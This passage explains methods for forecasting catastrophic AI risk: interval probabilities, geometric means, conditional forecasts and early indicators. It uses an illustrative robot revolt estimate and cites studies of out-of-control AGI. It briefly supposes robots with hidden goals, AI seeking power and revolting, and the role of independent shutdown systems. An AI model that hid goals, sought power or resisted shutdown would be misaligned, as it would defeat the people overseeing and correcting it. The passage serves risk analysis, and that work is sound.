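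### Ranges, conditional forecasts and early indicators

A forecaster can be more honest about uncertainty by giving a range of probabilities instead of one. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes these ranges, called *interval probabilities*, and suggests comparing them to familiar events such as coin flips. The illustrative range for a robot revolt runs from slightly less likely than eleven heads in a row (0.05 per cent) to slightly less likely than a double six with two dice (2.8 per cent). An official can see from this that the forecaster thinks a revolt is unlikely but does not know how unlikely.

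A single average can hide how widely the possible results vary. Bates calculated a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, but argued that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A few very dangerous possibilities can pull the average up even if most are fairly safe. In the robot estimate, if each input is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, independently of the rest, the average result is about 0.5 per cent, but half of the combinations give 0.22 per cent or less.

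The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. If one expert says 10 per cent and another says 0.1 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent, but the *geometric mean*, the square root of the two multiplied together, is 1 per cent. A commenter on the essay *Dissolving AI Risk* thought it presented the geometric mean as the right choice with far too much confidence.

Ranges also have limits, because the list of steps may be wrong. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. He also argues that a person with no reason to favour any outcome should put the probability of doom higher than a simple layered model first suggests, because of how the model's layers of protection relate to one another.

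Conditional forecasts are more useful to a government than a single overall probability, because the risk depends on what the government does. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a successful revolt at 0.4 per cent if robots have no independent shutdown system and 0.1 per cent if the law requires one. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is only a rough estimate of the law's effect, since governments might pass such laws only after serious incidents, when the danger is already higher. Forecasters should therefore say whether they mean that the law causes the lower risk or is only correlated with it.

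Early indicators give people results before the final event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group most wanted to know about progress in making AI safe. The sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, so one test is unlikely to satisfy both groups. Neither group expected the often-debated economic effects of AI over the next few years to change its mind much.

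Forecasters could choose indicators for each step of the robot estimate. Repeat orders from factories would help show whether capable fleets will exist. Inspections that found hidden goals in robot software would affect the estimate for the second step, and also for the third, because they would show that people can detect such goals. If a government bought several thousand robot guards and let one official control them all, the estimate for a coup should rise, but the estimate for a revolt would hardly change.
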